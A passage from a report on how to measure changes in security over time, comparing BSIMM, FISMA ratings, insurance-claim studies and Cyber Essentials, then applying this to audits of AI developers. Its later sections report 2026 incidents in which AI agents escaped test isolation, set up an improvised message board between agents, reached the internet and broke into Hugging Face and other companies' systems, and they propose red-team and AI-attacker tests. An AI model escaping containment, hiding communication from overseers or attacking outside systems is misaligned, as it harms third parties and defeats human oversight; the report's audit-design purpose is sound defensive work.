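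The table also contains two declines, and the number of companies carrying out the activity fell in round 2 for ten of the 125 activities. Even those figures understate how often companies stopped doing something, because companies that start an activity offset those that stop. For example, the number of companies keeping executives informed of their legal and privacy obligations rose only from 29 to 30. Six companies had started doing so, but five others dropped out of the count. Synopsys says some of the five had stopped and others had their old results removed from the data, so a reader can't tell how many stopped. An auditor could avoid this by keeping every company's past results and publishing starts and stops separately.

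A company can stop a security activity without becoming less secure. Weir and colleagues found that companies most often dropped activities such as publishing guides for secure installation and using secure coding standards. They think developers had taken over responsibilities that a central security team used to enforce. An assessor who records a lapse should therefore check whether another safeguard has replaced the missing control, because in that case the score may fall without any increase in risk.

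### Learning the test

Companies can read BSIMM's list of activities before the consultants assess them, and the report encourages them to plan their next steps using their scorecard. As with questionnaires, some of the rise in scores may therefore come from learning what earns points, although adopting an activity because it is on the list is still a real improvement.

The 54 companies gained about 4.6 points a year between their first and second assessments, and the 19 gained about 4.2 a year between their first and third. If most of the gain came from learning how to answer, scores would probably have risen mainly at the second assessment and then levelled off. The similar rates are only weak evidence against a one-off learning effect, because the 19 companies stayed longest and may have been the most committed.

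The activity descriptions also leave room for interpretation. Weir and colleagues had two people who knew the material well independently sort the 121 activities then in BSIMM by whether developers carried them out and whether the activities prevented, detected or responded to weaknesses. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was only 0.51. After discussing their disagreements, including how to treat work shared between developers and the security team, they reached 0.89 on the next attempt. Sorting activities is a different task from finding out whether a company does them, so neither figure measures agreement between BSIMM assessors.

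The scope of an assessment can also change between rounds. Some companies use BSIMM to measure individual business units, and in the year before the thirteenth edition, the assessors added units at five companies. A company that started with its best unit and later included the rest could see its score fall even if every unit improved.

### FISMA and federal agencies

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires a yearly independent evaluation of each US federal agency's information security. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, does the evaluation or hires an outside auditor to do it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the inspectors general's council, CIGIE, write the scoring standard with others. One of the standard's stated goals is to assess agencies' progress (Farm Credit Administration Office of Inspector General, 2025).

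FISMA has five maturity levels: ad hoc, defined, consistently implemented, managed and measurable, and optimised. An agency generally needs to reach level 4, managed and measurable, for its inspector general to call its programme "effective".

By that measure, the largest agencies hardly improved between 2020 and 2023. CIGIE (2024) analysed anonymised ratings for those years and, according to MeriTalk, found that the number of large agencies with effective programmes rose by only about 4%. There are 24 large agencies, so this presumably means four percentage points, or one agency.

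The change over a single year gives a different impression. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* reports that inspectors general rated 18 of 23 large agencies "not effective" in 2021 and 15 in 2022, so the number of effective agencies rose 60%, from five to eight. But if three agencies each switched ratings by chance, all three would move in the same direction one time in four, so this is weak evidence of progress even if no agency got worse. The figures leave out the Defense Department, which CIGIE's group of 24 includes, but one agency can't account for most of the difference between a good year and a flat period.

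The standard also changed in 2022, when the ratings moved to a multi-year cycle, according to OMB and CIGIE's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025). Since then, evaluators have used a set of core metrics every year and added supplemental ones that vary. The three-agency gain may therefore be partly due to the new set of questions.

Evaluators have also changed how they combine the ratings. They used to take the most common level in a group of metrics, and now they calculate an average. Suppose an agency's ratings on five metrics are 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1. Its result would fall from 4, which counts as effective, to 3. Another agency with ratings of 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5 would go up from 3 to 3.8, even though neither agency has changed its security. OMB and CIGIE could show the effect by publishing the same year's ratings under both rules.

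### The latest agency ratings

The ratings for the 2025 fiscal year show how differently agencies perform under the same law:

| Agency | Result for fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Level 4 overall, and on 19 of 25 metrics |
| Farm Credit Administration | Effective, and still maturing |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Not effective, for the sixth year in a row |
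| Small Business Administration | Largely ineffective, and below the baseline in nine of ten areas |
| Veterans Affairs | Deficient in areas including access controls and incident response |

The EPA received the same overall rating in fiscal 2024 and 2025, but the two audits used different sets of questions. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* used a standard with five main functions and nine areas for 2024. EPA Office of Inspector General (2026) rated the agency at level 4 again using the 2025 standard, which had six functions and ten areas. If the added questions were harder, the EPA may have improved slightly and still received the same rating. Rating the 2025 evidence on the 2024 questions as well would show whether it did.

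A pass mark can hide improvement that happens below it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services Compliance with the Act* reports that the accounting firm EY rated the department at level 3 on the core metrics and level 1 on the supplemental ones. If HHS had risen from level 2 to level 3 on the core metrics over those six years, it would still have been rated "not effective" every time.

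Low ratings on supplemental metrics can also lower an agency's average, but that shouldn't count as a decline if nobody rated those areas the year before.

FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration is at the top level for incident response but falls short in almost every other area. An agency that responds very well to break-ins may still be poorly protected against them.

CliftonLarsonAllen, the outside auditor for the Department of Veterans Affairs, found serious weaknesses, but the department said the findings were lacking, according to FedScoop. In a dispute like this, a published list of findings gives outsiders something to examine, which an overall rating of "not effective" would not, but only retesting the disputed controls would show who was right.

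FEDweek reports that agencies and the inspectors general who rate them told GAO that some of the existing metrics weren't useful, and GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) recommended better ones. Inspectors general blamed ineffective programmes partly on weak management accountability and gaps in standards. A maturity rating can show that a control has been missing for six years, but someone still has to make the agency install it.

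### When a rating rises on its own

The White House's separate ratings of agencies' cybersecurity improved much faster. PubKGroup's *Government’s Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board* reports that the number of agencies "managing risk" rose from 33 in fiscal 2017 to 62 in 2018 and 72 in 2019.

The inspectors general's ratings never showed a similar rise. In 2021, inspectors general still judged more than three-quarters of the large civilian agencies ineffective. Both results could be true, because the White House count included many small agencies, which tend to do better in the inspectors general's ratings too, and because an agency could be "managing risk" without coming close to "effective". But the rise from 33 to 72 is poor evidence that agencies had become secure, since inspectors general, using a stricter outside check, soon afterwards found that most large ones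 hadn't.

BSIMM is an example of the opposite error. Between the seventh and eighth editions, the average score across all companies fell from 33.9 to 33.1, although 29 of the 36 returning companies had improved. TechBeacon attributes the fall to newcomers with less developed programmes. Weir and colleagues likewise found little consistent growth across the industry until 2015, followed by a strong rise. Newcomers can distort any average this way, as Mistral did in the AI Safety Index. Following the same companies avoids that error but makes it matter more which companies return.

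### Who comes back

By April 2020, only 70 of the 211 companies in the data for Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* had been assessed more than once. Some of the other 141 had joined recently and may have returned later. Others may have lost interest, cut their security budget or expected a bad result. *BSIMM* reports that companies that keep returning tend to score higher. This could mean that assessments help, that companies with good programmes enjoy being assessed, or both.

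Repeated assessments can overstate an industry's progress, even when every score is accurate, if companies that improved are more likely to return. Suppose 50 companies gain 10 points over three years and another 50 lose 10, so the average change is zero. If 30 of the companies that improved return, but only 10 of those that got worse do, the returning companies show an average gain of 5 points, and three-quarters of them have improved.

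The 54 returning companies in BSIMM's thirteenth edition started close to the general average. This makes it less likely that they were much better than others from the beginning, but they may still have been more determined to improve. Of the 130 companies in that edition, 48 (37%) are known to have scored higher the second time. If all 76 companies without a second assessment had also improved, the figure would be 95%. The true share is between 37% and 95%, but it can't be determined more precisely from the data. BSIMM also removes old results, so a company that takes part only once eventually disappears from the total.

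Selection is much less of a problem for FISMA because large agencies can't opt out, which may be one reason its results look worse. But CIGIE found that the number of small agencies with reported ratings varied from year to year and didn't investigate why, so selection could still affect the trend for small agencies.

The gap between the two programmes comes partly from selection and partly from how they score progress. They cover similar periods, about 33 months for BSIMM and three years for CIGIE's study, but a BSIMM score rises whenever a company adds a single activity, while a FISMA verdict changes only when a whole programme reaches level 4. If an inspector general had counted the activities that each agency added, the agencies might have shown steady progress too. And if BSIMM had set a pass mark of 60 points, most of the companies that improved might have failed both times.

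For AI developers, a legal duty such as the one in Illinois would reduce selection, as long as companies can't leave by switching to a weaker federal law. The risk is greater with voluntary audits, because there are only six or eight leading developers and one refusal could change the group's apparent trend. Developers could agree to the date of the second audit before they see the result of the first, and the auditor could name any that pull out. The last score of a developer that pulls out should stay in the published series, marked with its date.

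### Pairing inside and outside ratings

BSIMM and FISMA scores both report what an assessor found, but neither shows how far the organisation would have misjudged itself. Some public programmes collect both self-ratings and outside assessments. Under the UK's GovAssure, government departments rate their own cybersecurity and outside reviewers check the ratings. The World Health Organization asks countries for a yearly self-report (SPAR) on their readiness for health emergencies, and outside experts separately assess that readiness in Joint External Evaluations.

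As with the defence contractors' scores, the gap between an organisation's self-rating and the outsiders' rating shows how much the organisation overstates its score only if both ratings use the same questions and date from about the same time. If the outsiders come two years after the self-rating, the gap may include real changes since then.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory service on nuclear security, IPPAS, sends experts who make recommendations instead of giving a score. A follow-up mission then checks what the country has done about them. This avoids arguments about averages and keeps attention on particular weaknesses. But a count of completed recommendations, like a count of closed findings, doesn't show how serious the problems were or whether other safeguards have lapsed.

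What a programme assesses limits how much an AI auditor can borrow from it. Oxford University's Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, for example, reviews whole countries. A country can become better prepared by passing a law or training more specialists, but neither shows whether a company has protected its model weights. OWASP SAMM is closer to a developer's work because it measures how organisations build secure software. Its *Benchmark Report* covers only 30 assessments, mostly of multinationals, with an average score of 1.44 out of 3. The report is SAMM's first benchmark, so it can serve as a baseline for later ones but has no earlier edition to compare with.

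### From many organisations to a few AI developers

The best evidence of real change in either programme is the spread of particular safeguards in BSIMM. Assessors found the newly added cloud security controls at none of the companies in the ninth edition, but at 79 of the 130 companies in the thirteenth. Companies were moving their software to the cloud at the time, so they had plausibly begun to do something new. Outsiders can confirm some other changes. In round 2, for instance, ten more of the 54 returning companies offered rewards for reporting weaknesses, and anyone can check whether a company advertises such rewards.

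There is less evidence for the rise in the total score. Weir and colleagues' study supports the claim that companies adopted more activities after 2015, but it uses BSIMM's own data, so it can't independently confirm the interview results. The FISMA results are harder to dismiss as inflated, because inspectors general keep publishing ratings that their agencies dislike. Those ratings may still miss gradual improvement, or show improvement only because the rules changed. Neither set of results shows whether higher scores lead to fewer break-ins.

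The gains seen in BSIMM are probably not a good guide to how much AI developers' scores would rise. The median company in Weir and colleagues' data had about 800 developers, 175 applications and a software security group of six people. Many companies were adding ordinary practices that other large companies already had. A frontier developer may already have most of those practices and need specialised safeguards against state-backed attackers. Such safeguards take longer to build and might add only a few points to its score.

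BSIMM's usual interval of almost three years between assessments is too long for AI developers, which replace their systems quickly. FISMA's yearly cycle suits them better, although organizations audited under FISMA have sometimes received the same poor result for years.

There are so few AI developers that BSIMM's averages are a less useful precedent than its record of which activities each group of companies started and stopped. An auditor can keep the same kind of record for a single developer and test every entry on site.

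The comparison below puts the two programmes side by side:

| | BSIMM | FISMA |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores | Consultants from the company that runs the model | The agency's inspector general or an outside auditor |
| What they check | About 20 interviews on which activities the company carries out | The agency's security programme and practices, with a sample of systems at large departments such as HHS |
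| Interval | 32.6 months on average between first and second assessments | One year |
| Repeat cases | 54 companies measured twice or more, 19 of them three times or more | The 24 largest agencies every year, and a varying number of small ones |
| Measured change | Up 12.5 points on average, with 48 of 54 companies higher | About one more large agency rated effective in 2023 than in 2020 |
| Did the standard change? | Yes, but recent additions explain only 0.7 of the 12.5 points | Yes, in both the questions and the way evaluators combine ratings |
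| Who can drop out | Any company | No large agency |
| Best reason to believe the result | Particular activities spread widely, and outsiders can check some of them | Assessors regularly publish unwelcome verdicts |
| Best reason to doubt it | Companies choose whether to return, and interviews can't show that a control works | A pass mark at level 4 hides improvement below it |

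## Testing scores against attacks and incidents

BSIMM and FISMA assessors don't record whether organisations with higher scores suffer fewer break-ins. Insurers can find out, because they ask customers about their security and later learn which ones had incidents. Their studies suggest that several ordinary controls lower the risk, especially when a company applies them everywhere. But most of these studies compare different companies over the same period, so they don't show what happens when one company raises its score. They also mostly concern ordinary cybercrime, not the theft of model weights.

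### Insurance claims and questionnaire answers

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of insurance records, from November 2020 to November 2021. The analysts turned each answer into a yes or a no and calculated a ratio:

ratio = share of companies without the control that had an incident / share of companies with it that had one

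An incident here means a claim, or a notice to the insurer about an event that caused no insured loss. A ratio of 2 means companies without the control had incidents twice as often as companies with it.

| Control, as the company reported it | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
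| Advanced security software on employees' computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| A target of fixing high-severity weaknesses within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| A target of fixing critical weaknesses within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

The highest ratio depends on the 4% of companies that lacked the control. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 companies, 20 of the 960 with the control have an incident, as do 5 of the 40 without it. The incident rate is therefore 6.0 times as high without the control. With two fewer incidents among the 40, the ratio would drop to 3.6.

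The last two rows look odd because the target for fixing critical weaknesses has a lower ratio than the target for fixing high-severity ones, which are less dangerous. Perhaps companies that quickly fix the less dangerous weaknesses are careful about everything else too. Marsh McLennan examined each control separately, so a ratio can include the effects of other controls that the same companies tend to have.

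Multifactor login had surprisingly little effect. The questionnaire asked about it for remote access, administrators' accounts and the most sensitive systems. Companies that answered yes to all three questions had a ratio of 1.44, but two of the questions had ratios below 1 on their own. By contrast, Meyer and colleagues found that multifactor login cut the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of 18 studies. The reviewers suggest that inconsistent rollout may explain part of the difference. Stronger attackers may also explain some of it.

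They also conclude more broadly that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports a similar result. Each 25-point rise in the share of computers running security software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. The analysis used answers from thousands of organisations (Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025)). These results suggest that maturity levels measuring how widely a control operates are more useful than a plain count of controls.

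Few studies test an overall score. Woods and Seymour cite one by Marsh and BitSight, a company that rates organisations by scanning their systems from outside. BitSight's overall score was the strongest predictor of claims, ahead of how quickly companies installed security updates. But an outside scan can't reveal how many employees can copy a file. Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman came closer to repeated measurement by following Fortune 500 companies' networks over time. They found that the number of open ports, which are potential entry points, predicted signs of compromise.

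Eleven of the 18 studies came from industry. Marsh McLennan's brokers sell cyber insurance, and Woods and Seymour list an affiliation with Coalition, an insurer whose data appear in their review. They argue that commercial bias is a less likely explanation because the evidence favours good maintenance over products that a company could sell. Insurers also lose money if they misjudge risk, though they don't have to publish everything they find.

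### When better security goes with more incidents

Attackers don't choose their targets at random. Woods and Seymour point out that financial companies often fall victim despite investing in the best controls, because more attackers go after them. This can make a useful control look harmful. In the following invented example, the control halves the risk for banks and for shops:

| | Companies with the control | Had an incident | Companies without it | Had an incident |
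|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Shops | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **91 (9.1%)** | **1,000** | **38 (3.8%)** |

Overall, companies with the control had more than twice as many incidents, but only because most of those companies were banks. *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk by Woods and Böhme, shows how simple statistics like this produce spurious results.

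Size can have a similar effect. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues studied web hosting companies and found that the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. An AI developer that trains a more valuable model may likewise attract stronger attackers and suffer more incidents than a rival with worse controls.

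### The Cyber Essentials figures

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five groups of basic technical controls. At the standard level, the organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. The "Plus" level adds independent testing. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology department (DSIT) commissioned from a consultancy, reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than organisations with the same policy and no certificate, based on claims from 2022.

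Comparing customers with the same policy removes some differences between the groups, but the certified ones may still, as DSIT concedes, have been more predisposed to good security to begin with. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, so certified organisations are an unusual group.

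On the day the evaluation appeared, the minister responsible cited a newer figure of 92% fewer claims and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme works (UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page also uses the 92%. Neither figure proves that certification caused the difference. The change from 80% to 92% isn't evidence of improvement either, unless both comparisons cover the same kinds of organisation. Even then, certified organisations' claims would have fallen from 20% of the others' rate to 8%, which could also happen if the others began to claim more.

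DSIT also cites an estimate by Such and colleagues that the controls deal with 99% of the weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. Woods and Seymour explain why a similar figure from the same research, 98.5%, is too optimistic. The researchers applied randomly chosen weaknesses to four imaginary companies, whereas attackers choose weaknesses that work. The researchers also assumed that each company installed updates promptly, which real companies often don't do.

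The evaluation surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Among the current or former holders, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats. But the organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their own understanding of security, and DSIT suspects overconfidence. Comparing claims between the standard and "Plus" levels would be more informative for auditors, because holders at both levels chose to join but only "Plus" holders have had their controls tested.

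### Why incident counts mislead

There are too few thefts to test scores the simpler way, by comparing the number of thefts before and after a developer's score rises. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in any year, and better security halves that chance. An auditor would need about 430 yearly records from before the change and 430 from after it to detect the fall reliably, according to the formula for comparing two failure rates. Each developer supplies one record a year, so six developers would take about 72 years to supply the first set.

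Counting smaller incidents gives larger numbers but adds another error, because a company can count only the incidents it notices. If a company has ten incidents in the first year and notices 30% of them, it records three. If it then improves its controls and monitoring, it might have five incidents the next year and notice 80%, so it records four. The count has risen although the true number has halved. Theft of model weights is especially easy to miss because the thief makes a copy and leaves the original in place.

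Companies also find more incidents when they have a reason to look. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar says that the earliest of the incidents the company disclosed in July 2026 happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so OpenAI's disclosure helped to raise Anthropic's count. On 1 July, a public count would have shown no such incident at either company, although models at both had already reached the internet when they shouldn't have.

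Finally, a company that publishes every incident will look worse than one that publishes only those it can't hide. Auditors should still record each incident, how the company found it, and how long that took. These details can help them identify a control that failed, even if the number of incidents is a poor measure of whether security is improving.

### Isolation that wasn't there

The 2026 incidents gave outsiders an unusual view of one control, the isolation of test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with each other. They found ways round both restrictions. Together with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it gives this sequence:

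| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents, the first entry on an improvised message board |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet from an environment that should have blocked it |
| Late May | An internal team sees some unauthorised messages and internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
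| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and starts repairs |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected system, and agents get back onto the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Another alert starts the investigation that connects the two |

A maturity rating based on the network settings could have been high throughout, since OpenAI had disabled internet access in many of these environments. An auditor also has to define detection, because the time it took depends on which events are chosen as the start and end. The alert of 27 June came 32 days after an agent first reached the internet, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate properly came after 54 days. Counting from the first message between agents adds 14 days to each figure. But one team had noticed something by the end of May, and the people who led the repairs in July didn't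 know about the message board or how much it mattered.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that safeguards the company already uses in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. An auditor who looked only at the products would have found effective monitoring, but OpenAI had not applied those safeguards to these tests.

Anthropic's three incidents had a different cause. A mistake in an outside tester's environment gave the models internet access, and the models, which were running with reduced safeguards, gained access to real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The post also mentions a case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had given the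 model internet access on purpose, so the failure was in keeping the model within its task, not in isolating it.

Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the three incidents. That is fair for its own network, but an audit covering only the company's own systems would have missed the problem. Anthropic had been strengthening its defences since early April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A score for its internal controls could therefore have correctly risen that spring while the security of evaluations was still being overlooked.

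Anthropic later added that it had found no warning of misbehaviour this serious when it audited the models before release. Developers therefore can't relax a model's isolation just because it has passed its behavioural tests.

### The announced fixes

Both companies have promised or made substantial changes. OpenAI described its changes in a blog post and a technical report, and CyberScoop reported one further detail, that OpenAI promised to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes.

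| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | More isolated test environments and less internet access | Stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests, and no internet by default |
| Monitoring | More monitoring of models' reasoning, and alerts within 30 minutes | Software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Checking | Regular automated security tests | Checks of the environment before each evaluation, including attempts by the model under test to escape |
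| Access | Tighter control over access to model weights | Fewer accounts with standing access to weights or customer data |
| Organisation | Centralised incident response | Common rules for outside organisations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards |

Some of Anthropic's changes, including most of the general security work, came before July. The company doesn't say how many accounts lost access to the weights, which an auditor would need to know for comparison with next year's number. Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal evaluations and found no escapes from its isolation software. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise elsewhere.

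Outsiders have examined the OpenAI incident more closely than the company's repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and everything OpenAI did after 13 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's account of what the agents had done (OpenAI, 2026). At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review of its own incidents by METR.

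None of these assignments is a retest of the fixes, so an auditor shouldn't yet count the fixes as verified. METR's later exercise against OpenAI's internal systems may have touched some of the repaired ones, but that wouldn't verify each promised fix. Retesting matters because a repair can fail, as one did in early July. OpenAI blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and restarted its tests, but agents were back on the internet the day it finished the rebuild.

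### Repeating the same attack

An auditor can learn about a developer's whole defence from how far skilled testers get in a simulated attack, without waiting for a real one. Mitch and colleagues include independent government break-in tests in the strictest security regime they sketch for AI developers, though they found too little public data to say which regime works best.

To compare two rounds, the auditor has to fix three things:

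- The objective, such as copying a harmless dummy file stored under the same rules as the weights.
- The starting access, such as an ordinary employee's account and laptop.
- The budget, such as four testers for three weeks, with the same limits on what they may do.

The auditor then records the time to reach the objective, the time to detection and every route the testers used. The results might look like this:

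| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Working days to copy the dummy file | 4 | 11 |
| Working days until staff raised the alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Route | An old contractor account | A forgotten backup server |

In the first round, the testers had the file for five days before anyone noticed. In the second, staff had eight days to stop them. The time an attack takes and the time staff take to notice it are more informative together, because a slow attack still succeeds if nobody is watching. The routes the testers used also matter. The contractor account no longer works, but the company evidently still loses track of copies of the file.

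The few managers who know about the exercise must decide beforehand whether defenders may stop the testers, and the rule must be the same in both rounds. If defenders may stop them, the time taken to reach the file measures the response as well as the controls; otherwise it measures only the controls. If the testers never reach the file, the result is "not reached in 15 days", because recording it as 15 days would understate the defence.

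Changing the attack team between rounds can distort the comparison. If a new team needed only 5 days in the second round, the measured time would rise from 4 days to 5, instead of from 4 to 11 with the same team. But a returning team already knows the network, so its second attack may be faster than a new team's. Having both teams attack separately in the same round gives a rough idea of the difference between them, and giving every team the same briefing reduces the returning team's advantage.

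Newly published techniques cause a similar problem. If researchers publish a new way to break into a common login system a month before the second round, the testers may finish in two days even though every control is as good as before or better. The faster time reflects a real risk, since attackers can read the same publication, but it doesn't mean that the company's security practices got worse.

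A single simulation provides only one observation, and its result depends partly on luck, even if the team and techniques stay the same. Marsh found that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. The rehearsals may help prevent incidents, or careful companies may hold more rehearsals.

### Better controls and better protection

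An auditor can separate the company's progress from the attackers' by running the second simulation twice, once with the first round's tools and once with current ones. Using an AI model as the attacker helps because it can be kept exactly the same, while human testers learn between rounds. Anthropic already has models try to break out of its test environments. Such attacks need strict containment, and Anthropic asks its partners to run escape attempts without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment.

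In this invented example, a model makes 100 attempts to copy the dummy file in each test:

| Round | Attacking model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first round's model | 40 |
| 2 | The first round's model | 15 |
| 2 | A current model | 38 |

The controls are clearly better, because the same attacker now succeeds 15 times instead of 40. Even so, protection has hardly changed, because today's attacking model succeeds 38 times. Without the new controls, that model would probably have succeeded far more often, so comparing only the 40 and the 38 would hide the improvement.

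The auditor has to keep the old model available, with the same instructions, software tools and computing budget, which may require an agreement with whoever made it. The 100 attempts aren't fully independent, since many may depend on the same weakness. The test covers only some of the routes to the weights, because a model attacking over a network can't measure resistance to bribery or burglary.

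The gap between the two results could grow quickly. In the July incident, OpenAI's models found and combined previously unknown weaknesses in several companies' systems. OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to reach comparable ability soon. It has a reason to stress the attacker's ability when explaining its own failure, but it also published a detailed timeline of what the models did. Anthropic says it concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Another sign is that the time needed to turn a newly found weakness into a working attack has fallen from months to hours.

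Ordinary controls become less effective too. Marsh McLennan notes that, since the incidents it studied, newer products have superseded the computer security software in its questionnaire. A company that still has the old software can truthfully give the same answer as before, even though the software now protects it less well.

The auditor should therefore publish a control score and a protection result, each with its date. The control score uses the fixed standard and shows whether the developer is doing more than it did last year. The protection result comes from the simulation with current tools and shows how well the defences stop a particular attacker. For the developer in the example, the report might read: "The developer passed 73 of 100 controls, up from 62. A current attacking model succeeded in 38 of 100 attempts, compared with 40 for last year's model."

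Managers can use the first figure to judge whether their security programme is working. Anyone deciding whether the developer can safely hold a more valuable model needs the second figure. They should also ask for a new test when attackers' tools improve, rather than wait for the next yearly audit.
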